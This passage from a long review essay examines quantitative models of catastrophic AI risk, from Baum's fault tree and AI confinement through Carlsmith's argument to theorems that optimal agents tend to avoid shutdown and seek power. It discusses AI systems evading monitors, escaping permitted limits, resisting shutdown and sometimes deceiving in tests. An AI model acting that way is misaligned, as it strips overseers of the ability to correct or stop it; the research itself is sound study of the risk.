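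Because three parameters are set to 1, each total is the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence is possible, somebody builds a self-improving seed AI, and nothing deters the result. The authors thought P₂ might be far below 1. If it were 0.1, the three totals would fall to about 5%, 1% and 2.5%, but Bostrom's would still be five times Goertzel's.

The weights also assume that either Bostrom or Goertzel is right about each parameter. Both could be wrong, and Baum and colleagues accept that allowing for other positions could move the resulting probability almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

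The tree also omits a route to catastrophe. Baum and colleagues note that if values converge, an AI that started with good values might drift towards bad ones. But the AND gate allows catastrophe only when humans have failed to give the AI safe goals at the start. If convergence were complete, and the final values had a 50% chance of being unsafe whatever the designers did, P₄ would make no difference and Goertzel's total would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, instead of 10%. Writing the argument as a tree makes this omission easy to find, which is more useful than the totals.

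### Why the two positions favour different policies

Baum and colleagues then used the tree to examine how strictly developers should confine an AI. Confinement means cutting the system off from unauthorised contact with the outside world, perhaps by disconnecting it from the internet and placing it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. This should lower P₃. But an AI with little human contact may have fewer chances to learn human values, which would raise P₄.

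Bostrom favoured strong confinement and proposed a single international project whose scientists would be isolated from the rest of the world except for one vetted channel. Goertzel wanted an open project because he expected an AI that interacted with many people and other AI systems to be less likely to go astray.

The inputs help explain why. With P₅ fixed, confinement reduces the risk if it reduces P₃ × P₄. In the worst case, confinement would remove any chance of teaching the AI good values and raise P₄ to 1. On Bostrom's position, P₄ is already 0.9, so confinement would still reduce the risk if it cut P₃ by more than 10%, from 0.6 to below 0.54. On Goertzel's position, P₄ is only 0.4, so confinement would have to cut P₃ by more than 60%, from 0.5 to below 0.2. Two people could therefore agree on the effects of confinement and still recommend opposite policies.

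Nobody knows how much confinement changes either parameter, and Baum and colleagues did not try to estimate it. They suggest reducing the trade-off by putting a large collection of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the enclosure for the AI to learn from.

### Measured and judged inputs since 2025

More recent work has tried to describe the routes to harm in more detail and connect them to evidence, sometimes without giving precise probabilities. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps six kinds of catastrophe step by step without assigning numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses fault trees, among other tools, and has assessors place risks in broad bands.

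Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, go furthest in combining data with judgement. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett of ASI-PATH.) Their main example is cyberattacks by people using AI. They estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed and how much damage follows. They combine the steps using AND and OR gates, and draw on historical records and case studies for a baseline of attacks without AI. To estimate what AI adds, they look at which tasks a model can solve on a standard test of hacking skill, and ask experts questions such as "If this is the hardest task the model can do, how likely is a criminal group to develop a particular piece of malware with its help?"

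This method measures the test score, but experts still judge what it means for real attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. Nine experts estimated AI's effect in one of them, and the paper also experimented with language models as substitute experts to produce estimates at scale. To check whether a human reviewer was paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging for cybercrime, which has a history to compare the numbers with. Loss of control has no such history, so the method helps least with the questions that divided Bostrom and Goertzel.

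Murray and colleagues also combine experts differently. For each run of the model, they pick one expert at random, with equal probability, and take all the inputs from that expert. With the numbers above, this would average the two totals and give 31%. Baum and colleagues average each parameter separately, with equal weights, and get 26% because this allows Bostrom to be right about one dispute and Goertzel about another. Using one expert at a time makes more sense if someone who is right about one parameter is likely to be right about the others.

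Huang and colleagues come closer to measuring the inputs for loss of control. They multiply scores for three factors: misaligned motives, the ability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The scores come from running 13 leading models through 29 sets of tests, including some for deception and self-preservation. The researchers then placed the models in 400 simulated cases and counted a failure when a model completed a harmful objective without being caught by a monitoring system. The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Across individual models and scenarios, it was 0.57.

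This is evidence that the factors belong together, and ASI-PATH had no comparable evidence. But the researchers built each simulated scenario from one element of each factor, so the simulations rest on the same assumptions as the score they test. The score also ranks current models by how closely they meet the conditions for loss of control, and nobody has shown how to convert it into a probability of catastrophe.

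Containment is also hard to measure. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) separates the chance that an AI agent tries to exceed its permitted limits from the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. The risk also depends on the number of attempts. If an agent has a 1% chance of escaping its limits and a 1% chance of finishing its task at each attempt, it has about a 9% chance of escaping within ten attempts. If both chances are 10%, the figure is about 45%. None of the 102 safety evaluations Bouke examined reported everything needed to estimate the whole process.

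The gates can give a wrong total even when the inputs are good. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, report that most current models assume their parameters are independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Allowing for this takes a lot of work, because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related. They also think modellers rely heavily on expert judgement partly to make up for what evaluations fail to measure. There are no past catastrophes to test a model against, so the workshop discussed partial checks, such as varying each input to see how much the result changes. In Baum and colleagues' tree, replacing Goertzel's value of P₃ with Bostrom's raises Goertzel's total from 10% to 12%, while replacing his value of P₄ instead raises it to 22.5%.

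## A software model of Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith, like Baum and colleagues, multiplied single-number estimates, however unsure he was of them. Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander tried to model that uncertainty in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, published in August 2023 as part of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project. They rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program that displays a model as a diagram of linked boxes, and let users replace each of his probabilities with a range.

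The model's developers hoped that making it open would help people on opposite sides of a polarised debate talk to each other. They cited a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on the same plan once they had a model to discuss. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because engineers can inspect an oil platform and nobody can yet inspect the future AI systems that Carlsmith's argument is about.

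### What goes in and what comes out

The user sets a probability for each of the six premises with a slider, and the software multiplies the six probabilities. The default period runs to 2070. The user can choose another end date, but the calculation does not use it, so the user has to adjust the probabilities to match. The user can also load Carlsmith's estimates or any reviewer's.

The main addition is second-order uncertainty, a spread of possible values for a probability. Someone who gives disempowerment a 40% chance is uncertain whether it will happen. They have second-order uncertainty if they also doubt the 40% figure, perhaps because an equally well-informed colleague says 5%.

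The software can base the width of the spread on how much the reviewers disagreed. It converts their answers on a premise into odds, takes the logarithms, measures how widely these vary, and assumes they follow a bell curve. The result, a logit-normal distribution, keeps every probability between 0 and 1. When a probability is high, a step down on the logarithmic scale changes it more than an equal step up. For example, a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by four gives 16 to 1, or 94%, a rise of 14 points, while dividing them by four gives even odds, or 50%, a fall of 30 points.

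The results depend heavily on whose estimates the user selects and how much spread the user adds.

| Estimates selected | Spread added | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Sample entries in the article's demonstration | None | 0.37% |
| Each reviewer separately | None | Median of 9.15% |
| Median of all reviewers | Reviewers' spread | 10% chance that it exceeds 17%, 5% chance that it exceeds 27% |
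| Reviewers, in a second graph | Reviewers' spread | 50% chance that it is below 1%, 10% chance that it exceeds 15% |
| Carlsmith | None | 5% |
| Carlsmith | Same increase for all six premises | Median falls to about 0.75% |

The percentages in the two rows with the reviewers' spread come from fitted curves. Martin and colleagues describe them as shares of experts, but 5% of a dozen reviewers is less than one person. High totals were also more common among the reviewers than in the curves. Soares, who alone makes up 8% of the group, gave more than 77%. The middle of the distribution is also different, at 9.15% for the reviewers' own totals and less than 1% on the second graph.

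One reason is that the software draws a value for each premise separately, so one set of values can combine one reviewer's alarm about alignment with another's confidence that people would recover from a disaster. Soares was alarmed about every premise, and separate draws rarely produce a set of values like his.

### Whether uncertainty lowers the risk

The last row of the table seems to show that the risk is lower than Carlsmith estimated, since his 5% falls to 0.75% when the user is merely less sure of the inputs. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist writing under the pseudonym Froolow, draws roughly this conclusion. Froolow wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making body that put the risk at 15% and gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction.

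Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but asked about catastrophe from an out-of-control AI assuming someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then simulated 5,000 respondents by picking one real person's answer at random for each question. The essay's headline estimate from these simulations is 1.6%, and the risk was below 3% for more than half of the simulated respondents.

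This happens because a product of probabilities can't be higher than the lowest of them. Five answers of 80% and one of 2% multiply to 0.7%, and raising the other five to 100% would only bring the total to 2%. When people's answers vary widely, six answers will often include at least one that is very low.

A smaller example shows how this affects different kinds of average. Let *x* and *y* be two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. In a conjunctive model, catastrophe requires two steps, which happen with probabilities *x* and *y*. In a disjunctive model, catastrophe happens if either of two safeguards fails, and the safeguards hold with probabilities *x* and *y*.

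| *x* | *y* | Chance of this pair | Risk if both steps must happen | Risk unless both safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 25% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.25** | **0.75** |
| **Median** | | | **0.09** | **0.91** |

With both inputs fixed at 0.5, the conjunctive model gives 0.25. Adding the spread lowers the median to 0.09 but leaves the mean at 0.25. In the disjunctive model, the same spread raises the median from 0.75 to 0.91 but leaves the mean at 0.75. Judged by the median, then, uncertainty about the inputs makes catastrophe look less likely in the conjunctive model and more likely in the disjunctive one.

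The mean stays where it is because of a general rule:

E[*xy*] = E[*x*]E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*).

E stands for the mean. The covariance, cov(*x*, *y*), is positive if *x* and *y* tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. If the inputs are independent, the covariance is zero, so the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however widely each input varies. The same is true for six independent inputs.

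In the Analytica model, the mean result does fall very slightly as the spread of the inputs widens. The software holds each input's median fixed, and an input above 50% has more room to fall than to rise, so its mean drops. Four of Carlsmith's six inputs are above 50%. When Martin and colleagues held the inputs' means fixed instead, the mean result did not change.

### Why decisions need the mean

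If 400 planets faced the conjunctive risk in the example, with a risk of 1% on 100 of them, 9% on 200 and 81% on 100, we should expect 1 + 18 + 81 = 100 catastrophes. An insurer who based premiums on the median risk of 9% would budget for only 36. The people on any one planet don't know which group they are in, so their chance of catastrophe is 100 in 400, or 25%. They should use this figure to decide how much to spend on prevention.

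Froolow's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which, like the median, gives relatively little weight to the few simulated respondents with very high totals. The ordinary mean of the same totals is about 9.6%, so only the 1.6% figure is below the Future Fund's 3% threshold. Much of the apparent fall in risk from 18.7% therefore comes from the choice of average. The rest arises because Froolow also averaged the answers to each question by their odds, which made the 18.7% higher than the product of ordinary means would have been.

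Froolow took the simulation method from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has detected alien civilisations although the galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars. They wanted to know how often the number of other civilisations falls below one, which depends on the spread of possible values as well as the average. If the galaxy is equally likely to contain 1,000 other civilisations or none, the average is 500, but we have a 50% chance of being alone. As Martin and colleagues point out, the probability of an AI catastrophe is instead a mean over the possible values of the risk, so the spread around that mean doesn't change it.

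Froolow is right that the spread does matter for deciding how much to spend on research. Suppose a safeguard would remove the risk completely but cost 30% of everything a catastrophe would destroy. Someone certain that the risk was 25% should refuse it and would gain nothing from further research. But if the risk might be 1%, 9% or 81%, as in the example, research could show which, and they would buy the safeguard only if it was 81%. Their expected loss, including the cost of the safeguard, would fall from 25% of what is at stake to about 12%. Froolow recommends that funders put much more effort into finding out whether the risk is high or low.

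The 14 survey respondents who described themselves as at least marginally expert differed from the full group of 42 mainly on one question. On average, they gave a 75.9% chance that an AI with the means to do great damage would go on to disempower nearly everyone, compared with 57.0% for the full group. On the other five questions, the two averages were within seven points of each other. This resembles the earlier split over Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, although people who call themselves experts on AI risk are likely to have already found it worrying.

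### What correlation changes

The calculations so far assume that the inputs vary independently. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities allow for links between the events, while the covariance measures links between errors in the estimates. For example, someone who is too hopeful about alignment may also be too hopeful about recovering from a disaster.

If *x* and *y* are always equal in the two-step example, the product is 0.01 half the time and 0.81 half the time, so its mean rises from 0.25 to 0.41. If one input is always high when the other is low, the product is always 0.09. Correlation can therefore move the mean risk anywhere from 9% to 41% without changing either input's spread.

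Froolow's survey shows a similar effect. Mixing answers from different people gave a mean risk of 9.6%, whereas multiplying each person's own six answers and then averaging gave about 17.3%. Some respondents skipped questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who gave high answers to some questions tended to give high answers to others. If all six inputs always rose and fell together, the median risk would equal the product of the six medians rather than fall below it.

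Keeping each person's answers together, as Murray and colleagues do by drawing one expert at a time, makes more sense if those answers reflect one coherent theory of how AI will develop. If they only reflect an optimistic or pessimistic temperament, mixing them with other people's answers may remove a bias. The Analytica model assumes independence, but Martin and colleagues accept that the true covariances are probably not zero.

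### Must everything go wrong, or must everything go right?

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, because catastrophe requires all six premises to be true. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, thinks there is a more than 90% chance that AGI leads to ruin within our lifetimes, because several things must all go right to prevent it. Somebody must find a way to deploy AGI that stops others from destroying the world, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation in charge must be run well enough to use the solution. If these three conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being met, the probability of ruin would be 87.5%. For that probability to exceed 90%, with the three chances still equal, each would have to be below about 46%.

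This difference arises because Soares makes a different claim from Carlsmith, that humanity is safe only if every one of several conditions holds. Rewording Carlsmith's argument can't produce it. We could restate his argument as "humanity is safe if at least one of the six premises is false", and his numbers would still give 5%. The choice between the two forms can matter more than any input. If a model has six independent inputs and the user enters 50% for each, the conjunctive form gives a risk below 2% and the disjunctive form gives one above 98%.

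The best case for the form of Carlsmith's argument is that people have many chances to prevent a disaster and don't need to plan for all of them. Humanity survived earlier threats without a complete plan, and Martin and colleagues note that many specialists think the world could muddle through again. A model that requires a fixed list of successes leaves out that possibility, and may also leave out responses nobody has thought of yet, such as a new kind of monitoring or an agreement between rivals after a serious accident.

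Soares can reply that the first serious failure may leave nobody alive to recover from it. Many organisations are trying to build AGI, and on his view any one of them could end the world. A careful developer's success doesn't help much if a careless rival follows a year later. To remove the danger, somebody would have to build an aligned system and quickly use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. If so, disaster is the default outcome, and survival requires a series of unlikely achievements.

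Soares's form makes more sense if alignment is extremely hard, AI systems become powerful very fast, and ordinary countermeasures fail, and Carlsmith's if progress is slower and there are many independent ways to reduce the danger. Evidence on those matters could support one form over the other. Someone has to choose the form before the software can calculate anything, so running it can't show which form is better.

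A model can also use both forms in different places, as ASI-PATH does with its gates. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, argues that AGI could quickly outperform humans through any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. That is an OR gate inside a single step, so someone could accept it and still keep Carlsmith's conjunctive form for the whole argument.

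Martin and colleagues suggest building a model in which survival requires several things to go right, and comparing it with the model of Carlsmith's argument. They also propose a shorter version of the argument with three inputs: when AGI arrives, how hard alignment is, and how likely a takeover is once a misaligned system exists. The shorter version would suit people who think a misaligned system would have so many routes to power that estimating the stages of a takeover separately is misleading.

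A later workshop on the model found other problems with the way it divides the question. The participants thought $1 trillion of damage was an unnatural halfway point for some takeovers, because an AI that gained power quietly, by manipulation and economic pressure, might never cause a visible disaster. They also noticed that alignment could be hard without every system being misaligned, since careful developers might already have safe systems that help defend against the dangerous ones. Anyone estimating the next premise would then have to average over worlds with such defences and worlds without them. The participants thought Carlsmith's form was biased towards optimism, but warned that switching to the opposite form would introduce a bias towards pessimism.

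Giving both forms equal weight is a judgement that can't be checked with the model, even if two people agree on it. In the two-input example, the conjunctive form gives a risk of 25% and the other form gives 75%. Equal weights produce a combined risk of 50%, while weights of 90 to 10 in favour of the conjunctive form produce 30%.

### Combining the model with an outside view

Some people find no particular mistake in Carlsmith's argument but still distrust it, because long, abstract arguments often turn out to be wrong in unexpected ways. Forecasters in a structured debate between sceptics and worried participants reacted the same way. Martin and colleagues tried to account for this distrust by combining the six premises, which are an inside view, with several outside views.

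One of the five comparisons treats AGI as a new species that could displace humans, as humans have displaced other animals. Another is with earlier predictions of extinction, which have a poor record. The others concern claims that one's own century is the most important in history, the general accuracy of long-range predictions, and forecasts that some technology will transform society. The new-species comparison favours worry, while the record of failed predictions mostly favours doubt.

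Doom predictions may have a poor record partly because of what Martin and colleagues call sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how hard other people will work to prevent a disaster they can see coming. The Cold War rivals, for example, avoided nuclear war despite their hostility. It is also easy to mistake a warning that something terrible will happen unless people act for a forecast that it will happen. Correcting for this bias probably matters less for someone who has studied in detail how people would respond to a particular threat.

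The software leaves users to turn these comparisons into a probability. They read the descriptions, enter a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the outside views point to catastrophe, and choose how much weight to give it. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's 5%, reads the outside views as implying 1%, and gives the inside view three times the weight. A simple weighted average is then 4%, or 3% with equal weights, which the workshop participants preferred. The weighting makes the person's general distrust of the argument explicit, but users still have to judge how much distrust is justified.

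### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more exact account of what these weights might mean. They were writing about the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth, which physicists had calculated to be minute. Any such calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

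P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is the probability if it isn't. The formula produces the weighted average of 4% if the person gives Carlsmith's argument a 75% chance of being sound and puts the risk at 1% if it is unsound.

The last term can be far larger than the calculated risk. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The two chances multiply to one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

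A one in 1,000 chance of error is not an especially pessimistic assumption. One safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in New York, used about 30 steps to put the risk from one danger below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a three in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Max Tegmark and Bostrom did find a flaw in the safety case, after the collider had been running for five years. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

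Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. Carlsmith's calculation is only a multiplication, so an arithmetic error is unlikely. Most doubts about his argument concern the theory, such as whether instrumental convergence applies to real systems, or the model, such as whether all six premises are needed.

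The formula affects extreme estimates much more than moderate ones. The table assumes a 10% chance that each argument is unsound, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is unsound.

| Source of the estimate | Risk if the argument is sound | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad's answers on the six premises | 0.00002% | 0.1% |
| Carlsmith's original answers | 5% | 4.6% |
| Soares, using his minimum | 90% | 81.1% |
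| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 90.0% |

The last term makes up about 2% of Carlsmith's adjusted risk but almost all of Thorstad's, which is 5,000 times the original estimate. Yampolskiy's implied chance of survival rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten. Anyone who wants to keep a figure very close to 0 or 1 must be extremely confident that the argument for it is sound, or have another good reason to expect the same result if that argument fails.

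For moderate estimates, the second term matters only if the argument has a good chance of being unsound. Suppose two people accept Carlsmith's 5% but give his argument a 50% chance of being sound. One thinks the risk would be 0.1% if the argument is unsound, and ends up at about 2.6%. The other thinks misuse or some unforeseen failure would still leave a 20% risk, and ends up at 12.5%. They agree about all six premises and about the chance that the argument is sound, but one estimate is nearly five times the other. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that P(X | not A) is usually the hardest number to estimate.

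Their remedy is to look for independent arguments. If two arguments for the same conclusion each have a 10% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments in this way, each covering the case where the earlier ones were wrong. Arguments about AI risk are harder to combine this way because, as Martin and colleagues observe, they almost always share many assumptions.

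## Theorems that optimal agents tend to seek power

Two of Carlsmith's premises, alignment difficulty and power-seeking, depend heavily on instrumental convergence. Since 2019 several researchers have tried to prove a version of that thesis in which "most goals" has an exact meaning. These theorems require no probability estimates, because their conclusions follow from the definitions. People who accept the proofs still disagree about how well the definitions describe the AI systems that companies train.

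### Rewards, policies and power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible over time. The agent multiplies a reward that is *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the next step, while one with γ near 1 is very patient.

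Engineers usually start with a reward function and look for the best policy. Turner and colleagues instead left the reward function open and asked which actions would be optimal for most of the reward functions an agent might have. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

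V\*(*s*, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state *s*. Subtracting R(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. The fraction in front converts this total into an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

### Shutdown against three other endings

Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off or keep running. If they switch it off, the world stays in one end state, S. If it keeps running, it reaches a junction where it can choose one of three other end states, A, B or C, and stay there. Each end state has a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently with every value equally likely. The power of S is 1/2, the average of a single draw, because the agent has to take whatever reward S has. The power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the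 highest of three draws, because the agent can pick the best of A, B and C.

For a very patient agent, only the end states matter. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so S is optimal one time in four and continuing to run is optimal the other three. An agent that cares only about the next step would compare S with the junction. Their rewards come from the same distribution, so it would prefer shutdown half the time. The tendency to keep running therefore depends on the agent's patience as well as on the number of end states it can reach.

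Turner and colleagues' result doesn't require the rewards to be independent. Any four different numbers, such as 9, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these put the largest number on S, which makes shutdown best, and the other 18 make it best to keep running. Swapping the reward of S with that of A, B or C turns each of the six into one of the 18, and no two swaps give the same assignment.

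A reward function's orbit is the set of all its rearrangements. When Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favor one action over another, they mean that in every orbit at least as many members favor the first action as favor the second. This definition avoids having to count an infinite set of reward functions. It gives every rearrangement equal weight, though the researchers acknowledge that some may be likelier than others in practice.

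The general theorem has two main forms. One holds for any discount rate, but requires the futures available after one action to contain a copy of those available after the other, once we relabel the states. Turner and colleagues call this kind of symmetry hard to satisfy. The other form says that agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future tend not to end up in any one resting state if they can reach at least two others. This applies to shutdown, and equally to a robot idling forever in one spot in the middle of a room. But the robot can pass through that spot and leave, whereas it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether to reach the other resting states.

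The agent in the shutdown example keeps running only because more of the outcomes that could be best are reachable by staying on than by shutting down. This explanation doesn't treat the agent as a person. Turner and colleagues cite LeCun among the researchers who suspect that fears of power-seeking come from doing so.

They also show that the thesis is not a tautology, because seeking power can be a detour. In one of their examples, moving north first leaves three final destinations open, while moving north-east leaves only two of those three but reaches them more directly. With uniformly distributed rewards, moving north gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal only one time in three, when the extra destination is the best of the three.

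Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. The theorems assume that the agent can see the whole state of the world and acts optimally, and real systems rarely do either. Designers of real systems also choose reward functions deliberately. Later work has tried to drop the assumption that agents act optimally and to account for training.

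### Imperfect agents and trained agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. Suppose every setting that leads to outcome set A has *n* rearrangements that lead to outcome set B, and no two rearrangements produce the same new setting. The procedure is then retargetable from A to B, and the settings that lead to B outnumber those that lead to A by at least *n* to 1. In the shutdown example *n* is 3, which matches the count of 18 to 6. The procedure can be a poor learner, provided that changing its target can change what it does. An agent that always chooses shutdown, whatever its reward function, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

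Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to argue that better training methods should make agents more retargetable. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards for items could send it to another room. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, could navigate the level and would probably go wherever the rewards were. By the same reasoning, today's agents may accept shutdown only because they can't carry out the complicated actions that would prevent it. If that is right, good behaviour by weak systems is little evidence of how stronger ones will behave. Turner and Tadepalli describe part of this extension to real systems as speculation.

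The same game also shows that the result depends on whether one counts first moves or final outcomes. Suppose that four of the player's five possible first moves are fatal and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If a procedure is retargetable over first moves, four times as many of its settings lead to a fatal move as to the safe one. If it is retargetable over final outcomes, most settings lead to survival, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli think that retargetability over outcomes is both more useful and more worrying. That is a plausible claim about how capable agents make decisions, but they have to assume it because the theorem does not establish it.

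In a footnote, they also cite Turner's own 2022 argument that reward is not necessarily what a trained agent tries to obtain. Reward changes the agent's network during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the finished agent will pursue reward in situations it has never met. On this view, a theorem about most reward functions applies to a trained agent only if reward functions reasonably describe the goals it ends up with.

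Krakovna and Kramar (2023), at DeepMind, took up that problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They start from the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin always sat at the end of the level during training. A reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end would have made the same behaviour optimal, so both belong to the set. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

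Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to states it never visited in training. Its training rewards don't limit how it values those states, so we can rearrange their rewards and still have a goal that fits the training data. In this version, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If it prefers shutdown, the reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for any state it could revisit often enough. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for any such state then makes the agent prefer to keep running. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which gives 3/4 for three states, as before.

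This theorem comes closer than the others to describing a trained system, but it requires strong assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks one at random from the compatible set, with each equally likely. They assume a patient agent and rewards that are never negative. (An agent that expected negative rewards might choose shutdown to stop them.) They also assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

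The result depends largely on that last assumption. Because the model gives each state a separate reward, we can't infer from the agent's training how it values the new states. Real systems may carry over what they have learned. An agent that learned to value stopping when its operators ask might also value stopping when they ask in a new setting. Krakovna and Kramar first define a goal as a set of favored and disfavored features of outcomes, then adopt separate rewards for simplicity. They list their assumptions and invite others to relax them or investigate how likely they are to hold.

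### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad had asked for a stronger case for instrumental convergence when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that the thesis runs together several claims of very different strength:

- **Goal realization:** some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
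- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's argument requires agents to pursue their goals in ways that lead to catastrophe. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Even fewer people would try to rule the world. An agent may therefore find power useful and still refuse some ways of getting it.

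Under the orthogonality thesis, an AI system might lack these human scruples. Thorstad wants a reason to expect that it will lack them, and he first examines the informal argument that developers will deploy misaligned systems.

Some misalignment seems almost certain to Thorstad, but it could be trivial. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Catastrophe requires a system that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or that cares so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. Thorstad considers two ways this might happen. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. Or an agent may learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored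 the chests once keys were plentiful.

Thorstad objects that these are very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to speed up the research by giving everyone tumours, a plan the computer scientist Stuart Russell had used to illustrate the danger of a badly specified goal.

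This is good evidence that a capable system need not take an instruction as literally as Russell's example requires, but weaker evidence about what such a system will do when it acts for itself. A system that understands what people want to hear can give the right answer without caring about it, and Apollo Research found in tests that leading models sometimes deceive when they have a reason to. Thorstad acknowledges that a misaligned system may have an incentive to hide its goals, but he and his opponents disagree about whether undetected faults will be large enough to cause disaster.

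### Whether the theorems close the gap

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues, and thinks that much of his criticism applies to its successors too. His first objection concerns the theorem's conclusion, that agents tend to avoid shutdown. This would explain why a system already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

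An agent that wants to keep running has some reason to disarm the people who can switch it off. Thorstad agrees that this would supply the missing step if the agent thought it had to disempower humanity completely to avoid shutdown. But hiding a copy of itself or making itself useful might be enough. Agents with very different goals would also seek power in the technical sense, since an agent that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would want to be in a good position to do it.

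His next objection supposes that developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent there does things like counting sheep, and it can move freely within the network but can never leave. The example above had three end states besides shutdown. If Dreamland has nine, it contains nine of the twelve end states, and a patient agent with independent random rewards has a three in four chance of preferring to go there. If counting end states tells us how real agents will behave, developers can make them safe by offering them Dreamland.

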